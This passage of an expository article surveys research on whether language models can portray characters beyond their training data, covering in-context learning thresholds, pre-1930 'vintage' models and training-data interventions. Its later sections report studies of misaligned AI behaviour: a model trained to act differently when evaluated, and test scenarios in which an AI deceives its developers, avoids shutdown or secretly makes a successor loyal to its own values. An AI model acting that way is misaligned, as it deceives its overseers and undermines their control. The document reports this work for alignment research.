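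A network might look general only because its memory of the training tasks is blurred. Andreas's description of a language model as a "smoothed version" of human text suggests something similar for authors. To test this for tasks, Raventós and colleagues replaced each training task in the list estimator's prior with a small cloud of similar tasks, and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this estimator, so it had learned more than a blurred list of its training tasks.

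This is the clearest analogue of the dispute about characters, because both answers can be written as formulas and compared with the network's predictions. The list estimator is the strictest form of replay, while ridge regression gives some weight to every possible task. The same architecture and training procedure can produce either, depending on how many tasks the training data contains.

The analogy has a weakness. Each of the eight numbers in a new task is usually well within the range of values in the training tasks, so the task only combines familiar values in a new way. Success on such tasks rules out replay above the threshold, but recombination could also explain it. The network's general solution also depended on the distribution the training tasks came from. When the researchers drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell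 curve, networks above the threshold learned the best estimator for that distribution instead.

The threshold depends on the network and how it is trained. *Weight decay*, a penalty on large weights during training, lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat. A smaller network with four layers instead of eight had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Making that network deeper or wider raised the threshold, but widening the larger network had no effect. The threshold also rose with the number of dimensions, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks with 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32. This growth is slow compared with the volume of possible tasks, which increases exponentially with the number of dimensions.

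### Why the threshold exists

A network that solves new tasks in this experiment has not reached the minimum of its training loss. When Raventós and colleagues trained the smaller network for four times as long, its threshold did not change, which suggests that undertraining is not the cause.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the threshold as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorising the training tasks gives a lower loss, but the memorised list gets longer with every task, while the general rule stays the same length. If training favours simple solutions, a network will use the general rule until it has seen enough data for the list's lower loss to outweigh its length. With three fitted parameters, the paper's model predicted transformers' outputs almost perfectly in three settings, including regression. It also predicts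 that networks trained on a moderate number of tasks will generalise first and memorise later, and that the delay before memorising grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked inside a two-layer transformer to see how this happens. They trained it on sequences from K Markov chains, each a table of the probabilities of the next symbol given the current one. The network can memorise by identifying which chain produced a sequence and using its stored table. It can also generalise by counting which symbols have followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain but needs a longer sequence.

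Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds, one of them at about 94 chains. Below it, the network memorised. Near it, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either memorised or generalised, with few in between. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to competition between two circuits. The circuit that predicts better early in training becomes dominant, and the other stops improving. Slowing the development of the generalising circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the network the identity of the current chain raised it tenfold.

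With between 94 and about 7,000 chains, the network first learned to generalise, then switched to memorising if training continued. The upper figure is an estimate, extrapolated from how long the switch took with fewer chains. Above it, the network should generalise indefinitely, because the part that turns a chain's identity into a table can't store so many tables.

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) mathematically derives a transition from memorising to generalising in an attention network simplified enough to analyse exactly. A similar analysis, *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), finds that the error on new tasks rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

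Xie and colleagues trained their networks on a mixture of five concepts, far below any of these thresholds, and the networks could not learn new concepts from a prompt. That failure is therefore weak evidence about a model trained on text by millions of authors. However, a large language model can memorise far more than any of these networks, which would raise its threshold.

### Tasks outside the range of the training data

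Separating recombination from universality requires new tasks that lie outside the range of the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) did this with linear regression in ten dimensions. Each task was a weight vector of the same length, and so a point on a sphere, and the training tasks came only from a cap around one pole. A 90-degree cap covers half the sphere, and a 180-degree cap covers all of it.

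Networks trained on caps of less than about 120 degrees did well on new tasks within the cap but worse outside it. Above 120 degrees, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. With noisy outputs, the change came at about 135 degrees. The list estimator's counterpart here, a Bayesian estimator with the cap as its prior, cannot estimate a task outside the cap, so these networks again did better than the optimum for their training data.

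This is strictly extrapolation, because with a cap of 120 degrees, a task's component in the direction of the pole ranges only from 1 down to −0.5, and the network still works at −1. But in ten dimensions, a 120-degree cap already covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, and a 135-degree cap more than 99%, so very little is left to extrapolate to. The result is more impressive in three dimensions, where a 120-degree cap leaves out a quarter of the sphere and the change still came at about the same angle. The number of layers in the network also made no difference to that angle.

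A trait entirely absent from the training data corresponds to a direction in which no training task has any component. Goddard and colleagues cite work by Hill and colleagues that comes close to this case, in which networks failed on test tasks at right angles to the training tasks.

All the tasks on the sphere also follow the same kind of rule, so a network that has learned the rule can apply it to any of them. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested several kinds of rule by training transformers on mixtures of function families, such as straight lines and waves. At test time, a network could pick the right family from a few examples, and it then predicted about as well as a network trained on that family alone.

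The same network did badly on functions that added a line to a wave. When either the line or the wave dominated, it made reasonable predictions from that family, but when both contributed substantially, its predictions became erratic. It also did badly on waves with extreme frequencies, which made up only about 100 of the billion examples in its training data. The only sign of blending came from a network trained on two closely related families, linear functions that use only 2 of their 20 inputs and linear functions that use all 20. On functions that used around four inputs, its predictions fell between those of networks trained on just one of the families.

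The failure on blends suggests that a language model may know two character traits well and still be unable to combine them. But the training data in this experiment contained no blends, while a language model's training data includes many, such as the cowardly soldiers and devout gangsters of fiction. The model could learn from these examples how to combine two traits it has never seen together.

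Some combinations are also harder to learn than others. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) points out that nesting one function inside another is harder to learn than adding or multiplying them, because the inner function changes the inputs that the outer one receives. A cheerful judge may simply be a judge who speaks cheerfully, but a paranoid judge is closer to the nested case, because paranoia changes what she takes the evidence to be before she judges it.

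*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) studies tasks made of T steps with D options for each, giving Dᵀ tasks. Transformers that wrote out the intermediate steps became almost perfect on unseen tasks as the number of training tasks increased, while those that didn't did only slightly better than chance, however many tasks they had trained on. A language model might therefore manage combinations of traits that it can't produce directly if it plans what a character believes and wants before writing her lines, although the experiment didn't involve characters.

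### Playing better than every player in the data

Ability, which we can measure precisely in some fields, gives a second test of whether a model can go beyond its sources. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on chess games from the website Lichess, written as text. Each model's training data included only games by players rated below a cap, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. The text gave the moves and result of each game, but no ratings or picture of the board.

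The outcome depends on the *temperature*, a number by which the software divides a model's scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as it predicts the players would. Lower temperatures favour the more likely moves, and near zero the model always plays the most likely one.

Suppose five players each find the good move in a certain position 60% of the time and otherwise each make a different blunder. A model that imitates all five gives the good move a probability of 60% and each blunder 8%. At a temperature of 1, it plays exactly as well as they do. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results, which raises the good move to 92%, and near zero the model never blunders. The effect is like a vote among the five players. But if all five made the same blunder 60% of the time, a temperature near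 zero would make the model blunder every time.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, at a temperature of 1, a model that matches its data perfectly can't beat the best of its sources, provided every source is equally likely to have played in any given position. The model's moves are then an average of the sources' moves, and an average can't exceed the maximum. At low temperatures, the model can beat its best source if its most likely moves are good enough.

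The models trained on data capped at ratings of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, well above anyone in their data. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players vary less in their moves, which leaves fewer individual errors to average out, and they found less variety of moves in the data with the higher cap. But the two successful models stopped at about the same rating, so 1500 may also be roughly the limit for a network of this size playing without a board.

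Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, presumably those where a weak player is most likely to blunder. The 1500-rated player is a new character in that none of the players in the data were so consistent, but she is still familiar, because each of her moves is one that many of them would have played. Zhang and colleagues say their result gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

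Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways to outperform one's sources. They created simulated experts who write about a fictional world, and trained language models on what the experts wrote:

| Route to a better answer | What each expert knows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging out errors | A random 20% of the facts, with different errors for each expert | Over 80% correct with 100 experts |
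| Relying on the right expert | As little as 1% of the facts, with more knowledge of some areas, which the expert writes about more often | Nearly all correct with enough experts |
| Combining what different experts know | One area only, while the question needs facts from two | 34% correct, against 20% for simple guessing rules |

The third route comes closest to a new kind of ability. A question might ask for the capital of the country where someone was born, when one expert knows the birthplace and another knows the capital. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples in which a single expert combined two facts, which fits the idea that a model has to see things combined before it can combine them. Accuracy reached over 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate fact. But Abreu and colleagues note that this turns one hard question into two easy ones that some expert could answer,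 and that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

### Who would write a superhuman text

In the 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that a text predictor's ability need not stop at the level of the people who wrote the text. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two large primes, each followed by the two primes. The page's author only had to choose primes and multiply them, but a model predicting the page has to factor each product, which is far harder. Similarly, a scientist writes down the result of an experiment after seeing it, but a model has to predict the result before seeing it.

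The argument is sound about what training rewards, but it doesn't show that training succeeds, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to factor large numbers this way. It also concerns what the network can do, which may differ from what its characters can do. A network that could factor large numbers would use the skill to predict the web page, but it would still write a schoolboy who gets his sums wrong if the story was about one. To write a brilliant mathematician, it would need to represent a speaker that good and give that speaker enough weight.

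*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2023), considers whose writing a powerful predictor would imitate if someone prompted it for a piece of research better than any human could write. The most plausible source of such a text may well be an AI system instead of a human genius. Hubinger and colleagues see this as a danger, because a good predictor would then write what such a system would be likely to write, and the system might be hostile.

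In terms of the five questions, this character may be reachable without being faithful. People have written a lot about superhuman minds, so a model can easily learn how one is supposed to talk. But no human author could supply an example of such a mind's work, so the quality of the research depends on what the network itself can do. As with the chess models, training on weaker sources can provide some of that ability, but only where the sources make different mistakes and the right answer is already the most common one.

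### What a threshold for characters would mean

Whether a language model is above the threshold depends on the number of distinct characters relative to the size of the space they fill and to the model's capacity. The web has many more authors than 2¹⁵, but that alone doesn't show that language models are far above the threshold. For regression, the researchers chose all three quantities. For text, Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide a corpus into tasks or how to measure their diversity, and Yadlowsky and colleagues say the same about families of tasks and what it would mean to blend them.

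A model might also generalise some traits and memorise examples of others. A corpus could contain enough varieties of politeness for a model to learn politeness as a general scale, but so few hermits that it memorises each one. The model would then write a convincing speaker at any level of politeness, but its hermits would all resemble the few in its data.

The regression tasks came from a known distribution over one simple space. Above the threshold, the network counted as general because it could handle new tasks from that distribution. Characters have no such known distribution. If the distribution is people who write, a model above its threshold would be good at portraying new people, but these would be far from covering every possible mind. If the distribution includes every character someone could invent, the corpus is a very uneven sample of it, more like a cap on a sphere whose size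 nobody has measured.

The regression prompts were also unusually informative, because sixteen pairs are enough to estimate eight numbers quite closely. The researchers could then check each prediction against the correct answer. By contrast, a one-line description of a tax inspector leaves most of her character unspecified, and there is no formula for what she would say next.

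## Models trained only on text from before a chosen date

Recombination and universality differ on characters whose traits are missing from the training data, and a date cutoff guarantees that such characters exist. If a model's training text ends in 1930, we know without reading the text that it contains no software engineers, Cold War diplomats or chatbots. A model trained this way is called a *vintage language model*, a term from the AI researcher Owain Evans.

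Some of these characters have precursors in older text. Ada Lovelace published a procedure for Charles Babbage's planned calculating machine in 1843, and Karel Čapek's play about rebellious robots appeared in English in 1923. A model could combine such sources into something like a programmer or a talking machine, but it couldn't learn Python's syntax or a chatbot's manners from them.

### talkie and its modern twin

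In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest vintage model they know of. The model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

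One of their tests measures the *surprise* of a text in bits per byte. This is −log₂ q(x), the quantity that training minimises, divided by the text's length in bytes (a byte is roughly one letter of English). They calculated it for nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a New York Times feature. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

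A second test comes closer to testing a character missing from the training data, the programmer. Levine and colleagues gave vintage models of several sizes a standard set of Python exercises, with a few example programs in the prompt and 100 attempts at each exercise. The vintage models did far worse than modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

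Levine and colleagues take this as a hint that talkie understands inverse functions. Ciphers are much older than 1930, so talkie could have learned from its training text that decoding reverses encoding, and the prompt supplied the notation. A prompt can therefore provide at least a little of what the training data lacks, and the model can combine it with what it learned in training.

talkie also did worse than its twin on tests of general knowledge, but removing the questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. On basic language understanding and arithmetic, the two performed similarly. For the rest of the gap, Levine and colleagues suspect badly scanned text and a different mix of subjects.

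Levine and colleagues hoped to release a successor at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. In mid-September, they still described this on their page as a hope, and searches found no release.

### How well the cutoffs hold

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They tested the cutoff on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the last four centuries. TypewriterLM's average surprise was 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. talkie's figures were 1.14 and 1.61. talkie's gap of 0.47 bits per byte makes a 100-letter description of a later event typically about a hundred trillion times less probable than an equally long description of an earlier event. The modern model Llama 3.1 showed no comparable rise over the same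 centuries.

A few leaks can go unnoticed in an average, so Luo and colleagues also asked each model about particular events. The models included three smaller vintage ones, GPT-1900, Mr. Chatterbox and TimeCapsuleLLM. Google's Gemini judged whether each answer contained correct information that wasn't already in the question.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Events known before cutoff | Events known after cutoff |
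|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (chat version) | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (larger chat training set) | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The test found no leaks in the smallest models, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because those models showed almost no knowledge of earlier events either. The result for talkie is more convincing, but the test covered only events within Gemini's knowledge, so it could miss leaks about obscure ones.

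In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) tested cutoffs with individual words. He trained three small models, the largest with 349 million parameters, on Polish text from 1800 to 1918, and measured how well they predicted sentences containing 14 terms from the period and 14 later ones. The largest model averaged 0.89 bits per byte for period terms and 3.95 for later ones, where lower is better. Bielik, a modern Polish model more than four times the size, scored 1.39 and 1.26. A general difference in quality wouldn't explain why the period model did better than Bielik on old vocabulary and far worse on new.

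Kocur had used many of the later terms to filter the training text, so the test partly measured his filter. When he repeated the test with 14 words he had never used for filtering, such as the Polish for penicillin, radar and helicopter, the result was almost the same.

The later terms differed greatly in surprise, as recombination predicts. The Polish for "second world war" had a surprise of only 0.73, below the average for period terms, because each of its words was ordinary in 1900. "NKWD", the Polish abbreviation for the Soviet secret police, had a surprise of 8.17 because it did not appear in the model's training data.

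Ranke-4B, by Göttlich and colleagues, is a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Luo and colleagues describe the family but didn't include it in their tests. Researchers could use its range of cutoffs for a different experiment, asking each model to play an air-raid warden and finding the earliest cutoff at which the character is convincing.

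### Characters from after the cutoff

The most direct test is to describe in the prompt a character from after the cutoff and see whether the model can play her. For example, one could tell talkie, in words a reader in 1930 would understand, about a woman who writes instructions for an electrical calculating machine and spends most of her day looking for misplaced commas, because a single one stops the machine. The developers of talkie, TypewriterLM and Wieszcz-XIX don't report a test of this kind.

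talkie might well write her a believable bad temper, since the corpus contains plenty of clerks, machines and tedious work. If the story required her to produce a working program, the coding results suggest that she would manage little more than a variation on an example in the prompt. She would then be reachable but not faithful.

The closest published evidence uses prompts that name later things without explaining them. Kocur gave his largest model eight openings whose natural completion was a fact from after 1918. The model dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, treating the union as one between dynasties. In both cases, it matched an unfamiliar name to the closest thing in its training data. It might have answered differently if the prompts had described what the names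 referred to.

talkie's forecasts also draw on what was familiar. Asked about 2026, it described a Europe of a billion people, with railways across the continent and steamships that take ten days between London and New York, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our…*. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days, so this future is slower than the present of talkie's latest sources. A cutoff in 1930 doesn't make the speaker a person of 1930, because the corpus also contains a great deal of older writing. Likewise, most of TypewriterLM's text dates from between 1800 and 1900, although its cutoff is 1913.

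In the same article, talkie's output described a second world war as unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though it included a warning about "smouldering animosities" in Europe. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable* reports that talkie predicted for another user that a world war would occur in 1936. People in 1930 held both opinions, and different prompts or random choices may have led talkie to imitate different kinds of forecaster.

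The historian Benjamin Breen looked for less familiar speakers by turning single neurons in talkie up or down and asking it "Who are you?" *Who does Talkie say it is?* collects answers that include an Egyptian who cleanses sins, a water-hen and Rebellion personified. Even these odd characters have precedents in old books, since talking animals and personified vices are stock figures of fable and allegory. But the collection favours the most striking answers, so it doesn't show how often talkie produces such characters, or whether it ever produces one without a precedent.

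### What differs besides the date

When later text leaks into a vintage model's training data, the model's range of characters looks wider than its cutoff allows. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed three of his laws, two of them with the wrong year. It can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. If a vintage model plays a convincing diplomat from 1950, it might therefore be drawing on a misdated book rather than recombining earlier text.

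Despite this knowledge, talkie told The Decoder that another world war was unlikely. The network may contain information that a speaker with a 1930 outlook doesn't use, or the leaked text may be too sparse to affect most conversations.

Later text leaks into the training data because library catalogues contain wrong dates and new editions of old books add prefaces and footnotes. An early version of TypewriterLM contained information about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to the journal of the House of Representatives, which had passed their date filter because the series began in 1789. Scanning software that uses a language model can also insert modern facts into the transcript of an old page.

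Even a small leak of later text can contain many characters. Kocur estimates that such text makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of his corpus. The upper figure is about 12 million words, roughly the length of a hundred long novels. That figure is probably too high because it counts everything in one of his sources by writers and translators who lived past 1918, even if they wrote it earlier.

Other differences, such as transcription errors in the training text, make the range look narrower. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Kocur tried to correct twenty passages of his corpus by hand but had to give up on nine because the scanning software had merged columns or lost parts of sentences.

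Vintage models are also weak for their size. On a test of everyday common sense, talkie scored 50%, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with roughly an eighth as many parameters. If talkie writes a flat and confused programmer, that may be because it writes many characters that way. Comparing talkie with its modern twin, which is the same size, helps test this, but the twin's training text has fewer errors as well as being more recent.

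Some of the gap between these models and modern ones comes from the wording of the tests. Luo and colleagues had a modern model rewrite common-sense questions about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, in old-fashioned prose. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while the modern Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. A model can therefore seem unable to play a character when only the wording of the prompt is unfamiliar.

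It is harder to keep modern influences out of the training that turns a vintage model into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on questions and answers derived from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and collections of fables. They then trained it to write replies that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated highly, and finally trained it on conversations between talkie and another version of Claude. Sonnet's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters wrote in lists after this process, like a web article.

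A judge with modern preferences was enough to cause this without anyone adding a web article to talkie's pretraining text, so the chat version isn't clean evidence of which characters the old text makes available. It is some evidence that such characters can be trained, since talkie now answers questions much as a chatbot does. Futurism quotes Duvenaud as saying that talkie still can't work out the cutoff date of its own knowledge.

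Luo and colleagues used a stricter method. Every reply in TypewriterLM's chat training could contain only words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of function words such as "the". Modern models still helped write some of the questions and choose the examples, so the method reduces modern influence without removing it.

A corpus can also leave out people who lived before its cutoff date. Books from Harvard's library make up 98% of TypewriterLM's text. A farm labourer of 1880 who never wrote anything, and whom nobody described in much detail, could be nearly absent from it.

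Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, turn several of these problems into four requirements for experiments with historically bounded models:

- *Historical grounding*: researchers must say which sources the model's picture of the period rests on, and what those sources leave out.
- *Temporal integrity*: the cutoff must hold for the whole system that people use, including its chat training and any added instructions. Asking the model about its cutoff can't establish this.
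- *Interaction specification*: researchers must report how they chose the prompts and replies, because a careful selection could create the very contrast they are looking for.
- *Comparative attribution*: researchers must report what else differs between the vintage model and the modern one. No available pair differs in the cutoff alone, so an effect belongs to the whole package of differences.

### Modern models playing the past

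A modern model is trained on most of the digitized text from 1905, along with later writing about that year. It has difficulty playing a journalist from 1905 because its training data also covers what happened afterward.

Kocur tested this with spelling. Before 1918, many Polish newspapers wrote *-cya* at the end of words that are now spelled with *-cja*. He gave the opening of a news item to two modern models, Bielik and the smaller papuGaPT2, neither of which was trained to follow instructions. A header described the item as an excerpt from a 1905 newspaper, in the spelling of the time. The models used the modern form in about 97% of cases, much the same as without the header. When he instead put four real passages with the old spelling before the prompt, the share of modern forms fell to 45% for Bielik and 77% for papuGaPT2. It fell to 3% for his own largest model, given the same passages.

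The modern models may have been predicting correctly. A header that introduces an excerpt from an old newspaper is typical of textbooks and websites, which often modernise the spelling, as Kocur's own collection of transcribed literature does throughout. If a model is viewed as a mixture of speakers, the header is good evidence of a modern editor quoting an old newspaper, and only real period text makes the journalist of 1905 more likely than the editor.

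Spelling is also a strict measure, because some newspapers of the period already used *-cja*. Under the same header, none of Bielik's 64 continuations contained any of Kocur's listed modern words, while 13 of papuGaPT2's did. Both models are much weaker than current chatbots, which follow instructions and could probably apply a spelling rule if someone explained it.

Facts that a character must not know are a harder problem. Yakura and colleagues cite earlier work showing that telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended at some date doesn't reliably remove later knowledge. The instruction is least reliable when the later fact is only a cause or consequence of what the question asks about. Suppose a user asks a model playing a banker in early 1929 where to put their savings. The model can easily avoid mentioning the October crash, but it may still have the banker recommend cash.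 The reply contains no anachronism, so a reader would have trouble telling whether the banker is cautious by temperament or because the model's training data covers the crash.

Yakura and colleagues therefore used talkie for an experiment with 240 people in Britain and the United States. Half talked to talkie and half to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Participants tried to predict how their model would judge situations such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support the household. Beforehand, both groups believed that people a hundred years ago cared more about being kind and honest than people do today. The average rating of people in the past fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale among those who talked to talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the other group.

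talkie's opinions were evidently different enough to change what people thought of the past. Whether they were the opinions of 1930 is another matter, and Yakura and colleagues don't claim that they were. The comparison was also with GPT-5.5 as a modern model, so it doesn't show how well GPT-5.5 would have done at playing someone from 1930.

The two kinds of model need opposite kinds of help. talkie lacks the skills and vocabulary to play a programmer, and a prompt can supply these only a little at a time. Bielik needs no new knowledge to play the journalist, but real articles from the period made him more convincing after a description had failed to. More text from 1929 might improve the banker's style and opinions, but it wouldn't remove information about the crash from the model's weights.

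## What happens when characters are added to the training text

A date cutoff shows how a model behaves without certain characters. Researchers have also run the opposite experiment, adding text about a new character to an otherwise unchanged corpus and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. They train the model on this text with the ordinary objective of predicting the next token and don't reward it for behaving like the character, so any change has to come from the text.

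### Learning a character from a description

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned the base version of GPT-3 on sentences about seven invented chatbots. One of them, Pangolin, answers in German, and another, Aardvark, replies to a country's name with that country's calling code. The training text described Pangolin but contained no example of its answers. The researchers then asked the model a question in English and told it to reply as Pangolin. The prompt did not mention German.

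After training on 300 copies of each description, accuracy across the seven chatbots was at most 6%, compared with 2% before training. Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading. When they instead used 300 differently worded versions of each description (such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin"), accuracy rose to 17%. Larger models did better. Even the smallest could learn to state what each chatbot does, so the hard part was acting on the description. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine facts from two documents. The best model scored 9%.

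These are low scores, but a description can matter even when the model seldom acts on it. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA-7B on all the descriptions and another on the same data without those of Pangolin. They then trained both copies by reinforcement learning to write film reviews as Pangolin, giving up to one point for a positive tone and ten points for writing in German. After 500 steps, the first copy wrote in German 88% of the time. The second could presumably write German too, since it came from the same base model, but it didn't do so often enough for the reward to have any effect. A description can therefore affect what a model learns in later training by making a behaviour more probable.

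A real corpus contains conflicting descriptions of the same character. To imitate this, Berglund and colleagues attributed descriptions to two invented news sources that disagreed about every chatbot. When one source had been right about 75% of the chatbots whose behaviour the model had seen, the model's answers about new chatbots matched that source's description 92% of the time. However, the model only had to state what each chatbot does, and early attempts to have it act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

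Later experiments have used descriptions of the trained model itself. Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained Nvidia's Llama Nemotron on documents in which it adds type hints (labels for the kind of data a piece of code handles) to its Python programs only when someone is evaluating it. After this training, the model added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. Marks and colleagues argue that statements about the Assistant are evidence about its character, just as examples of its behaviour are, so both should shift the persona distribution.

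### Text about well and badly behaved AI systems

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether what people write about AI affects how an AI assistant behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text.

The researchers wrote 4,174 questions about what an AI should do in a difficult situation. Each offers an acceptable action and a *misaligned* one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding being shut down. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. For each of 2,671 questions, other language models wrote thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. The AI chooses the acceptable action in some documents and the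 misaligned one in others, and the text explains why it rejected the alternative. The researchers added about 5.5 billion tokens of one type of document or the other, roughly 1% of the training text. For a further comparison, they removed most text about AI from the original corpus.

This is how often each base model chose the misaligned action when the prompt cast it as an AI assistant:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
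|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, even on questions that none of them were written for. Memorised answers therefore can't explain the effect on those questions, although the questions with and without documents cover the same kinds of risk.

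A model whose choices didn't depend on the content of the two actions would score 50%, so scores of 45% and 51% are too low for a model that consistently predicts bad behaviour. They might come from a model that has learned no clear pattern of AI behaviour, or from one that predicts bad behaviour in about half the situations. The model trained with little text about AI did better than the ordinary one, which suggests that ordinary web text makes misaligned behaviour more likely. But Tice and colleagues got a much bigger improvement by adding good examples than by removing bad ones. They suggest that the filtered model's training text contained very few examples of an AI in a high-stakes situation, while the added documents showed an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it.

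All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. Afterwards, with a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model, 9% of the time compared with 34%. Surprisingly, the model trained on added stories of badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can suppress a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned it clearly. When they added stories of badly behaved AI only near the end of pretraining, however, the increase in misalignment lasted through post-training.

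Adding good examples late in base training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After post-training, a model that saw them only in the last 1% of base training scored 15.2%, against 13.2% for one that saw them throughout (lower is better). Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition because of the cost, and the test involved choosing between two written actions, which is far easier than behaving well over a long task.

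### A persona with lines of its own

Most of these documents describe AI characters from the outside. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) instead adds text written in the voice of an invented character. It defines a persona as "the set of latent characteristics that persist across documents from one speaker". For example, a person may write formally at work and casually to friends but hold the same values in both settings. Persona and situation together predict what the person writes. Under this definition, adding many passages from one consistent speaker can add a persona to a corpus.

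To specify this speaker, the researchers wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm, relationships and power. They gave a language model the constitution and the beginning of a web document, and the model wrote a short first-person comment on the excerpt, citing relevant articles by number. These comments, called *reflections*, averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training tokens. The researchers inserted one at a random point in each of 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the corpus. Half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier had rated as harmful, and the other half was harmless. A special marker before each reflection signalled the change of speaker, and the same marker later opened the assistant's turn in conversations. The network could not use a reflection to predict the rest of the document, so it predicted the original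 author's text as if nothing had been inserted.

The main comparison used five models with 3 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. Two were trained without reflections, and one of these also learned nothing from the harmful documents. The other three were trained with reflections throughout pretraining, in its final stage, or both. All five were then trained on the same 300,000 sample conversations, with replies in the persona's voice.

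On a test of 678 questions, the models chose between four actions, one of which followed the constitution, without the constitution in the prompt. The model with reflections throughout scored 66.7% and the ordinary model 55.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. On a separate set of moral dilemmas for AI systems, the model with reflections throughout chose a risky action 18.2 percentage points less often than the ordinary one. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the ordinary model favoured learning and creativity.

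Most of this difference appeared only after the sample conversations. At the end of pretraining, the two models scored 52.1% and 49.3% on the constitution test, a gap that could easily be due to chance, and they differed by 2.8 points on the dilemmas. The model may already have been able to produce the persona at that stage, but been unlikely to do so in response to a plain multiple-choice question. The conversations then attached the persona to the assistant, which Minder and colleagues call *persona binding*. When they used the same user requests but kept the original replies, which were not in the persona's voice, the reflections no longer gave a clear advantage on the dilemmas.

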